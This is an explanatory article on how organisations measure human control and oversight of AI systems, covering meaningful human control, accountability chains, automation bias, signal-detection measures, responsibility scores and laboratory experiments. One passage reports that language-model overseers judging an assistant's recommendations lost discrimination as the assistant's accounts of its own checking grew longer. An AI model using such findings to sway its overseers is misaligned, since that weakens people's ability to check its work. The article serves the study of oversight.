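# Choosing metrics for human control of AI systems

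## What human control means and what can be measured

Human control of an AI system is people's ability to direct, correct or stop the system, and so change what happens. Organisations that use AI to help decide about benefits, medical treatment, driving or weapons often have to show that people still have that ability. They measure it in several ways, and the same system can pass by one measure and fail by another.

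In an invented but ordinary case, a benefits agency runs a system that scans claims and flags those that look fraudulent. An officer opens each flag, reads a short summary, and either confirms it, which stops the payments, or rejects it. She handles 100 flags a day and confirms about 95. Her name is on every decision. In the staff survey she rates the system as dependable. She has never pressed the button on her screen that suspends the system.

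The reviewer's signature identifies someone who answers for the decision, and her survey answers reveal an attitude, but neither shows that she is in control. Her 95 confirmations could mean that the system is nearly always right or that she has stopped reading. To learn whether she would catch a wrong flag, someone has to find some wrong flags and check what she did with them. Someone also has to press the button to learn whether it works. Even these tests would not show whether fewer families lose money they were owed than would without her review.

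### Where the demand came from

Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. An early statement is *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but its military doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors as a small technical step that could be entirely legal. Article 36 objected that the phrase "human control" alone ruled out very little, since a person always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked instead for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements: adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a positive action by a human operator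 to start the attack; and accountability for the people who assess the information and carry out the attack. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), added that control must amount to more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction, a standard that the officer with her 100 flags may only narrowly meet.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists three ways people understood it: control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. The phrase is ambiguous in the same way at the benefits agency. Its officer decides about each flag but may have no say over the model or the cut-off score that determines who gets flagged.

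### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical account. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to processes that run partly through machines, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

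The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. The condition concerns what the system would do if things were different, which makes it harder to check than past accuracy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by responding to the snow behind the wolves. A photo of a husky in snow would have exposed the flaw. Similarly, a fraud model that had learned to spot late paperwork could look accurate until honest people began to file late.

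The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects. The condition can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one then meets both requirements, and the result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. An auditor who checked only for a named person at each stage would miss this gap.

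Scholars disagree about where in the chain of decisions people must exercise control. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the moment it happens. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, even when nobody takes part at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle because they think control in the moral sense need not be close in time or space. But they doubt that procedure alone secures it, because a commander can complete every step and still be unable to judge what the weapon will do. If they are right, an agency that studies only its front-line officer may be studying control at the wrong point in the chain.

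Their account also distinguishes control from good conduct. On this view, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot follow the laws of war, to gain an advantage, has control of it and is therefore culpable.

Practitioners have complained for years that none of this gives them practical guidance. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) collects those complaints and describes one attempt to address them, a model for automated driving that rates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and produces a score for the tracing condition.

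### Oversight, and when it works

Control is an ability, whereas human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". Oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways: people may take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, spot and correct its errors, or intervene so selectively that people and machine together do better than either alone.

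The word "reduced" implies a comparison between harm with the overseer and harm without her. If the fraud system makes almost no mistakes, the agency will record very little harm whether or not the officer reads anything, so her oversight will have reduced little or none of it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, come at the question from the overseer's side. An overseer is effective, they propose, if and only if she meets four conditions:

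- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", and so is a rejection that the organisation ignores by default.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would avert it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and follow through. Someone whose work is so dull that an ordinary person's mind would wander does not meet this condition, however well trained.
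- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

On their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and the right intentions. Gaube and colleagues build on this list and warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

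An agency can check most of the four conditions before anything has gone wrong, but to apply the harm test, it needs a record of outcomes and some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

### What an organisation can count

The measures in use fall into five families.

| Family | What someone counts or asks | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability-chain integrity | The share of decisions for which every recorded link back to people with the duty, information and authority to affect them is present and true | Whether the officer named on the file had the evidence and the power to reject the flag |
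| Trust | The operator's attitude towards the system, usually by questionnaire | Her survey answers |
| Compliance | Who follows whose instructions or rules, and how often | Her 95 confirmations, the suspend button, the agency's paperwork |
| Error detection | The share of the system's errors that people catch, and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly replace | Wrong flags she rejects, and sound flags she rejects |
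| Outcomes | Harm with the oversight in place, against harm without it | Families who lose money they were owed |

The first row includes the word "true" because a complete record can still mislead. Gaube and colleagues tried a documentation template on a hiring process and found two formally designated overseers, each of whom might leave the responsibility to the other.

Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, describe trust as a driver of people's decisions to rely on a machine or comply with it. Trust therefore precedes behaviour, and a high trust score is good only if the trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Chiou and Lee also think that measures of task performance and of people's perceptions miss how well the machine responds to the person in a changing situation. They are developing a rubric for that quality.

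"Compliance" needs the most care because people use the word for three different things. *Operator compliance* is how often people follow the system's alarms or recommendations. *Command compliance* is how fully and quickly the system does what its operator orders, including stopping. *Rule compliance* is whether the organisation meets its legal and procedural duties. A manager who reports "98 per cent compliance" could mean any of the three. High operator compliance can also hide poor command compliance, because an operator who accepts every recommendation never gives the stop order that would reveal a broken stop button.

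High operator compliance can be a good or a bad sign. If the system is usually right, operators should usually follow it. But *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, also produces high compliance. Suppose that five of the officer's 100 daily flags are wrong. If she rejects exactly those five, she complies 95 per cent of the time. If she instead rejects five correct flags and confirms all the wrong ones, she also complies 95 per cent of the time, but the agency ends up with ten errors instead of the five it would have had without her.

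Automation bias has causes other than laziness. Sterz and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychological research, point out that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work, and that a long run without bad consequences then leads to "learned carelessness". So as a system gets better, high compliance becomes more natural and people can infer less from it. Paperwork can also increase compliance, because an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let stand an output she knows is wrong.

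### From concept to verdict

The agency makes several decisions to judge whether an office has human control. It begins with a concept, such as control over each decision to stop a payment. It then picks an indicator it can observe and count, such as the share of wrong flags that the officer rejects. Finally, it sets a threshold, perhaps 80 per cent, and decides whether the office passes.

Each step can be challenged. Wrong flags found on appeal are probably not typical of all wrong flags, and undiscovered ones are never counted. This is the reason for planted-error tests, in which an organisation inserts known errors among real cases. The theory does not provide a basis for the 80 per cent figure. Gaube and colleagues ask for risks to be "sufficiently" reduced. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for a reasonable threshold and expect it to vary, so that a care robot would have to respond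 to a user's distress more reliably than a robot in a shop. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and explicitly leave aside how much is enough.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have kept the concept of human control but dropped some of the terms that pointed towards ways to measure it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the UN expert group's final report in September affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. After pressure from states including Russia and the United States, however, the text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which engineers could at least try to test. In November the states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left its legal force undecided, according to Anews' *UN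 sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### One quality or several

Choosing indicators also means deciding whether they reflect a single underlying state or are components of the thing being measured, a distinction psychologists know from designing questionnaires. Ten questions about anxiety are meant to reflect one underlying state, so the answers should rise and fall together, and dropping one question reduces precision only slightly. Socio-economic status is instead made up of income, schooling and occupation. A person can gain one without the others, and an index that left out income would measure something different.

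The agency can choose the cheapest measure if control resembles anxiety, but it needs all the measures if control resembles socio-economic status. In that case, a good average may hide the fact that one part of control is missing.

The accounts above all point to the second reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call both of their conditions necessary, and the "if and only if" in the definition by Sterz and colleagues makes each of its conditions necessary too, so an officer with perfect knowledge and a button that doesn't work is not effective. These accounts rely on analysis rather than measurements of real overseers, and there is some evidence that the parts vary together. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less causally connected to a drone crash and less knowledgeable. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*,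 a framework for weapons, likewise treats an operator's awareness as contributing to control over the context of an attack, then to prediction and finally to accountability.

Links of this kind would make the measures correlate in ordinary times, but one measure still could not replace another. If the suspend button fails overnight, the officer's survey answers the next morning will be the same as before. An organisation that wants to detect such failures is safer treating control as a bundle.

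An agency still has to decide what goes into the bundle, and the lists conflict. Article 36 calls for a positive human act for each attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not. They count a commander who deliberately launches an unlawful attack as in control, whereas she fails as an overseer by Sterz and colleagues' standard because her intentions do not fit the role. Whether an agency should examine its officers' motives and incentives, as well as what they know and the controls they have, depends on which account it adopts.

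## Formal definitions and a worked comparison of two systems

In this invented example, two benefits agencies each process 10,000 claims, one using System A and the other System B. Each system flags half of its claims as fraudulent, clears the rest, and makes 500 errors in total. A reviewer sees every output and either lets it stand or overrides it. Because each claim has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output produces a right decision, and overriding a correct output produces a wrong one.

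| | Output was wrong | Output was correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A: reviewer overrides | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| System A: reviewer lets it stand | 400 | 9,300 | 9,700 |
| System B: reviewer overrides | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| System B: reviewer lets it stand | 100 | 9,200 | 9,300 |

System A's agency has a complete accountability chain for every decision, and its reviewers give the system an average trust rating of 6.1 out of 7. At System B's agency, 86 per cent of the chains are complete and the average rating is 4.2.

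### Chains and trust ratings

Accountability-chain integrity is the share of decisions for which every link in the chain is present and true. Suppose each chain has five links: the system's output, the evidence the reviewer saw, her name, her authority to reject the output, and the manager who set the cut-off score. System B's agency documents each link correctly in 97 per cent of cases. If errors in the links are independent, the share of intact chains is 0.97⁵, or about 0.86. A manager who reported "97 per cent documented" would be right about the links, but about 1,400 of the 10,000 decisions would lack an intact chain. To keep 97 per cent of the chains intact, the agency would have to document each link correctly in 99.4 per cent of cases.

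Real gaps are rarely independent. If the same 300 files lacked all five links, 97 per cent of the chains would be whole, and if no file ever lacked more than one link, only 85 per cent would be whole. The agency has to count whole chains because it can't work out their number from the rates for single links.

A trust score is usually the average of several answers on a fixed scale. Some questions are worded so that a high answer means low trust, so researchers reverse those answers before averaging. In the laboratory study reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked people how much they had contributed to a joint decision, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They reversed the answers to questions such as whether the person had used the system's indications, so that a high number always meant the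 person had contributed a lot.

The resulting number has no fixed relation to reliability. A rating of 6.1 out of 7 is 87 per cent of the maximum, but it does not mean that the reviewers expect the system to be right 87 per cent of the time, so one average can't show whether trust is calibrated. Systems A and B are equally accurate but have different ratings, so if both groups use the scale in the same way, they can't both be calibrated. The ratings don't show which group is off. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who receive AI advice, also cautions that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

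### Compliance, detection and final errors

Operator compliance is the number of outputs that the reviewer lets stand, divided by all outputs. It is 97 per cent for System A (9,700 out of 10,000) and 93 per cent for System B. Raees and Papangelis list the same calculation as "agreement fraction" and found it in eight of their 22 experiments. They class it as a measure of reliance, but not of appropriate reliance, because it doesn't account for whether the advice was correct.

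The same compliance rate can go with very different results, as the example of the officer with 100 daily flags showed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, anywhere from a third to all of the final decisions can be right. Similarly, System A's 300 overrides could have left its agency with anywhere from 200 to 800 final errors, and System B's 700 overrides with anywhere from 200 to 1,200.

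Agreement also includes every case in which the reviewer would have reached the same answer alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) excludes those cases by defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. If System A's reviewers, working alone, would have disagreed with it 600 times, and all 300 of their overrides fall within those cases, then they accepted its recommendation in half of their disagreements, although their compliance was 97 per cent. To calculate this, the agency would need each reviewer's own answer before she saw the output, which an office does not get if it puts the flag at the top of the screen. Researchers collected that first answer in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

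The two measures of error detection need only the table above:

- Detection rate = wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs. This is 100 ÷ 500, or 20 per cent, for System A, and 400 ÷ 500, or 80 per cent, for System B.
- False override rate = correct outputs overridden ÷ all correct outputs. This is 200 ÷ 9,500, or 2.1 per cent, for System A, and 300 ÷ 9,500, or 3.2 per cent, for System B.

The false override rates are much lower than the detection rates, but they apply to nineteen times as many cases. System B's reviewers correct 400 errors and create 300 new ones, so an agency that published only the 80 per cent detection rate would greatly overstate how much the reviewers help.

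Over-reliance rates from different studies can also differ in what they count and what they divide by, so that one can't be converted into the other. If over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, System A's reviewers over-rely in 80 per cent of the cases where the output is wrong. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix counts only the cases in which people changed a right first answer to a wrong one because of the AI, and divides that number by all cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed.

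The final errors are the wrong outputs that stand plus the correct outputs that reviewers override. System A has 400 + 200 = 600 and System B has 100 + 300 = 400. Without reviewers, each agency would have had 500. Reviewers reduce errors only if more than half of their overrides are right. That share is 33 per cent for System A and 57 per cent for System B.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer can raise her detection rate without getting better at her job, because she would catch every error if she overrode every output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to say that she has seen one of them. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI systems in these terms, as a search for cues that something is wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*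 (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. This would change the example, because an agency that counted unfair treatment as an error would no longer have exactly 500 errors.

In the standard version of the theory, each output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The theory represents the spread of suspicion in each group as a bell curve, with the same width for both. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The *criterion*, written c, describes how much suspicion she needs before she overrides. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means she is reluctant to override.

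Researchers can calculate both from the detection rate H and the false override rate F. The formulas are the ones that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, about 84 per cent gives 1 and about 16 per cent gives −1. For System A, Z(0.20) is −0.84 and Z(0.021) is −2.03, so d′ is about 1.2 and c about 1.4. For System B, the two values are 0.84 and −1.86, so d′ is about 2.7 and c about 0.5. System B's reviewers are much better at telling good outputs from bad ones, and they also need less suspicion before they act. (Z has no finite value at 0 or 100 per cent, so researchers adjust such rates slightly before they calculate.)

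| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability-chain integrity | 100% | 86% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Operator compliance | 97% | 93% |
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% |
| False override rate | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Final errors (500 with no reviewer) | 600 | 400 |

System A scores better on paperwork, trust and compliance, yet its agency would have made 100 fewer errors without human review. An auditor can calculate those measures from the files, a survey and a log of clicks, but to calculate the detection rate, the false override rate, d′ and the final errors, someone has to find out which outputs were wrong.

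Two recent experiments show why a single accuracy figure can't replace d′ and c. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models instead of people as the overseers. Five models judged an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements, and the researchers varied the length of the assistant's account of its own checking. The overseers rejected 99.3 per cent of the faulty recommendations when there was no account and all of them when the account was most detailed. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible overseer wrongly rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent. It still caught almost every faulty recommendation, but its verdicts barely distinguished faulty recommendations from correct ones. Because the overseers were models, the results don't show how a claims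 officer would react to a longer explanation, but d′ and c would be calculated the same way for her.

Benk and Miller found that AI recommendations shifted people's decision threshold. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who received a recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was present. Their threshold, measured as the criterion, fell from a baseline of 1.16 by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. Participants who explored the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those with no AI.

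Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. That may be too strong, since a fall from 1.16 to about 0.8 still leaves people reluctant to say yes, and the experiment doesn't establish which threshold would be best. Benk and Miller also define a hit as spotting a theme in the words, while Chen and colleagues define it as rejecting a wrong output. A lower c therefore means that people are more ready to report a theme in the first study and to overrule the assistant in the second.

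### What each error costs

The comparison of final errors weights a missed error and a wrong override equally. If a wrong override is instead k times as bad as a missed error, the total harm, in units of one missed error, is 400 + 200k for System A, 100 + 300k for System B, and 500 for an agency without reviewers.

| Cost of a wrong override, compared with a missed error | System A | System B | No reviewer |
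|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 450 | 175 | 500 |
| The same | 600 | 400 | 500 |
| Twice | 800 | 700 | 500 |
| Three times | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Four times | 1,200 | 1,300 | 500 |

The two systems perform equally well when a wrong override is three times as bad as a missed error, and System A performs better beyond that point. But both are then worse than having no reviewer. System B's reviewers are worth having only while a wrong override is less than one and a third times as bad as a missed error, and System A's only while it is less than half as bad. An auditor who compared only the two systems could recommend A without noticing that the agency would do better to drop the review altogether.

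Using a single k is a simplification. Overriding a correct flag pays a fraudulent claim, while overriding a correct clearance stops an honest family's payments, and few people would consider these errors equally bad. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) give separate values to the two kinds of right decision and the two kinds of wrong one. They note that these values may be those of the operators, the system's designers or the organisation that deploys it, and that the three may disagree, but they don't include the people the decisions are about.

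A reviewer's best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The theory expresses this threshold as a ratio, β. She should override only when what she sees is at least β times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is correct. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, β is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one, which is 19 in the example. If a wrong override does k times as much harm as a missed error, β is 19k. The natural logarithm of a reviewer's actual β is c × d′, the product of the two numbers already calculated. For System B's reviewers, β is about 4. That threshold is right for an agency if a missed error does it nearly five times as much harm as a wrong override, a judgment the agency may never have made.

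The same theory can be used to estimate the most that new instructions could achieve. If System B's reviewers kept their sensitivity but overrode only on strong suspicion, they would make about 300 right overrides and 70 wrong ones, and final errors would fall from 400 to about 270. System A's reviewers have a d′ of 1.2, and one output in twenty is wrong, so their best threshold would have them override only about 25 outputs in 10,000. That would leave 495 errors, compared with 600 now and 500 with no reviewer. These figures assume that the bell curves describe the reviewers' suspicion fairly well, which an agency would have to check. If they do, a memo telling staff to override less often could stop the review at System A's agency from adding errors, but it couldn't make the review much better than none. For that, the reviewers need something that helps them tell good outputs from bad ones.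 Gaube and colleagues distinguish cases where the relevant cues are missing or arrive too late from cases where people fail to notice them through inattention, low motivation or poor training, and the two need different remedies.

### The reviewer's share of the decision

Detection rates and d′ measure how good a reviewer's interventions are. Douer and Meyer ask how much of the outcome is due to her at all. Their measure, for a system that recommends and a person who decides, is

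Responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

where X is the person's choice and Y is the system's output. The letter H here stands for *entropy*, a measure from information theory of how hard something is to predict. Its unit is the bit. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice that always comes out the same way has 0, and a choice that goes one way 95 per cent of the time has 0.29. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign.

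H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in the person's choice for someone who already knows the system's output. Dividing it by H(X) gives the share of her choice that the output does not account for. The measure is 0 if the output completely determines what she does and 1 if the output provides no information about it. It follows from the rules of entropy that

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together.

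Systems A and B each flag half of their claims, so H(Y) is 1 bit for both. Suppose that overrides are spread evenly over flagged and cleared claims. The reviewers' final decisions are then also split in half, so H(X) is 1 bit. With System A, the output and the decision are both "fraud" in 48.5 per cent of cases and both "clear" in another 48.5 per cent, while each of the two kinds of disagreement makes up 1.5 per cent. The joint entropy of output and decision is therefore 1.19 bits. Subtracting H(Y) and dividing by H(X) gives System A's reviewers a responsibility of 0.19. The same steps for System B give 1.37 − 1 = 0.37.

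Equation (1) of Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper has a misprint, which *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) repeats. Both subtract H(X) at the end, where the 2018 paper correctly subtracts H(Y). The misprint does not affect the results for Systems A and B, because H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. But if a reviewer decides by tossing a coin while her system flags one claim in ten, the correct formula gives a responsibility of 1 and the misprinted one gives 0.47.

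Douer and Meyer first applied the model to a weapon system that classifies targets and leaves the decision to engage to an operator. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the system is, and optimally combines its classification with her own observations. Under these assumptions, her responsibility rises with her own sensitivity and falls with the system's. In their main example, it drops below 20 per cent once the system's d′ is more than twice hers and is close to zero once it is more than three times hers. The result is the same whether she must approve each engagement or can only stop it, because the model ignores time pressure and the information flow is the same in both cases. They conclude that simple demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because a person may make the final decision and still contribute almost nothing to it.

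This is a serious objection to any audit that stops at the question of who decides. It is less clear that organisations should try to raise the score. Nothing in the formula refers to the truth, so it can't distinguish a useful contribution from a harmful one:

- A reviewer who answers at random scores 1, the maximum. She would leave the agency with about 5,000 final errors, and her d′ would be 0.
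- A perfect reviewer, who overrides exactly the 500 wrong outputs, scores 0.29 if those outputs are spread evenly over flagged and cleared claims. This is less than the 0.37 of System B's reviewers, who make 400 errors.
- A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0, the same as one who accepts everything, because her choices are just as predictable from the output.

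Assuming a rational operator rules out people who decide at random or simply oppose the system, and under that assumption a high score means that the person brings information the system lacks. But an agency that calculates the score from its logs knows only what its reviewers did, so it can't assume they were rational. In later laboratory experiments, people did not always combine the system's information with their own well. A score near zero still shows that the reviewers hardly affect the outcome, but the agency also needs a detection rate to judge whether a high score is good.

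The measure also requires a process that stays the same over time. If reviewers learn, tire or come to trust the system more, an average over a year's log combines several patterns and may describe none of them. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result settles.

### Judging one decision

The rates and scores so far describe many decisions, but after an accident or a scandal, investigators usually want to know about a single decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. Its chief executive resigned. Whether ignoring a warning justifies a resignation depends on how good the warnings were and what else people knew at the time.

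The first proposed measure compares the probabilities the person should have assigned, given all she knew, with those she would have assigned from the system's output alone and from her own observations alone. If the combined estimate is far from the system's and close to hers, most of the information was her own. The second measure, "reasonability", compares the expected payoff of her action, a, with that of the best action open to her, b. It equals e^(a − b), so the best action scores 1 and worse ones score less.

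In their numerical example, a fifth of all cases are real signals, and the system reports a signal. Given only this report, the probability that the signal is real is 72 per cent. The operator's own observation alone would put it at 1 per cent, and combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent. She rejects the signal, which turns out to have been real. By their calculation, she contributed 79 per cent of the information behind the decision. Her decision scored 1, meaning it was entirely reasonable, while accepting the signal would have scored almost 0. An investigator who looked only at the outcome would think she had ignored a correct warning.

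The reasonability score is easy to misuse because it depends on the scale of the payoffs. In the example, a right decision earns 10 points, a false acceptance loses 10, and a missed signal loses 20. Dividing all three payoffs by ten would not change the situation or the best action, but accepting the signal would score 0.2 instead of almost 0. Investigators would have to agree on the scale before they looked at the case, and the model provides no rule for choosing it.

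## Laboratory experiments on trust, compliance and responsibility

The responsibility formula predicts how much a perfectly rational operator would contribute to a decision. Douer and Meyer ran two experiments to see how far real people depart from that prediction. They also asked participants how much they thought they had contributed, so the experiments recorded behaviour, performance and opinions from the same people.

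### Contributing more and doing worse

Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. On each trial, a rectangle representing an item appeared on the screen, and the student accepted or rejected it. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so students could not be sure which were defective. A square turned red when a simulated classifier classified the item as defective, and green when it classified it as intact. Students earned a point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They learned immediately whether they had been right.

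Douer and Meyer adjusted the overlap between the two groups to limit how well a student could tell them apart. For half of the students, the limit was a sensitivity (d′) of 1, which allows about 69% correct answers at a neutral threshold. For the other half it was 2.3, which allows about 87%. Every student judged 100 items with a weak classifier (d′ of 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′ of 2.3). The first 50 of each 100 were mainly for practice.

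| Student's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Optimal responsibility | Measured responsibility | Best joint d′ | Measured joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model fits most rows well, but not the row for weak students with the strong classifier. These students should have relied almost entirely on the classifier, but they supplied almost half of the decision themselves. Their joint d′ was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone. At a neutral threshold, those values correspond to 84 and 87 right answers in 100, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. The classifier still helped them a great deal, since they could not have got much beyond 69 on their own. The human review therefore looks like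 a success if the auditor compares it with the person alone, but not if the auditor compares it with the machine alone.

The weak students with the weak classifier had the second-highest responsibility score, 77 per cent, and by far the worst joint d′.

Douer and Meyer blame overconfidence for the weak students' underuse of the strong classifier. A student who uses the classifier well demands much less evidence of a defect after a red square than after a green one. For the weak students with the strong classifier, the two thresholds should have been 3.9 standard deviations apart, but they were only 2.0 apart. These students had noticed which classifier was better, and they rated their own ability lower than the strong students rated theirs, but they still gave the classifier too little weight. Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation, because nobody had told them how accurate either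 classifier was, and 50 practice items may be too few to find out.

In the second experiment, all 30 students had a d′ of 1 and both classifiers had a d′ of 2.3. One classifier used a neutral threshold. The other had a very low threshold for showing red, so it caught 99.6 per cent of the defects but also flagged 65 per cent of the intact items. It showed red on about 80 per cent of the trials and was right in only half of those, but it was right 99 per cent of the time when it showed green.

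With a classifier that raises alarms readily, a sensible inspector would judge for herself after a red square (an alarm) and accept nearly every item after a green one (no alarm). The students handled red squares almost optimally but largely disregarded the green ones. Their joint d′ with this classifier was 1.0, the same as their limit without any classifier, so it had not improved their detection of defects. They rated its ability at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the other classifier, although the two were equally good at telling defects from intact items. If an agency lowered the cut-off score of its fraud system, staff could likewise start to distrust the system and ignore its clearances, even though the underlying model had not changed.

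Alarm researchers use *compliance* for acting on an alarm and *reliance* for leaving things alone when the system is silent. An overall operator compliance rate mixes the two and would have hidden that the students had a problem with only one of them.

The students' ratings of their own contribution ranked the conditions correctly. On a scale of 1 to 7, the weak students gave themselves 2.5 with the strong classifier and 4.3 with the weak one, and the strong students gave themselves 3.9 and 4.9. Across the six conditions of the two experiments, average ratings and measured responsibility correlated at 0.94. Because this correlation is between averages, it doesn't show that an individual reviewer's rating is a good guide to her contribution. Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests that the ratings depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on what the students had done.

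Douer and Meyer then asked whether a human who uses the system "remains responsible" for the classification. Weak students who had just worked with the strong classifier answered 4.3 on average, but rated their own contribution 2.5. They rescaled the two sets of answers and stressed that both follow the same pattern across conditions. The gap may be due to the different wording of the questions, but it is also consistent with people holding a person responsible for more than she contributes.

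### Counting what people do with advice

Most researchers who study advice from AI ask a person for an answer, show them what the AI recommends, and let them answer again, rather than calculating responsibility scores. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, did this with 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. Each dermatologist rated 24 sets of skin lesion images on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The researchers simulated the AI's advice, made it wrong in 5 of the 24 cases, and told the dermatologists beforehand that it was about 80 per cent accurate.

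One way to measure the effect of advice on a slider is the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A dermatologist who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and moves to 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The average weight in this experiment was about 0.1. The dermatologists gave correct advice very slightly more weight than incorrect advice.

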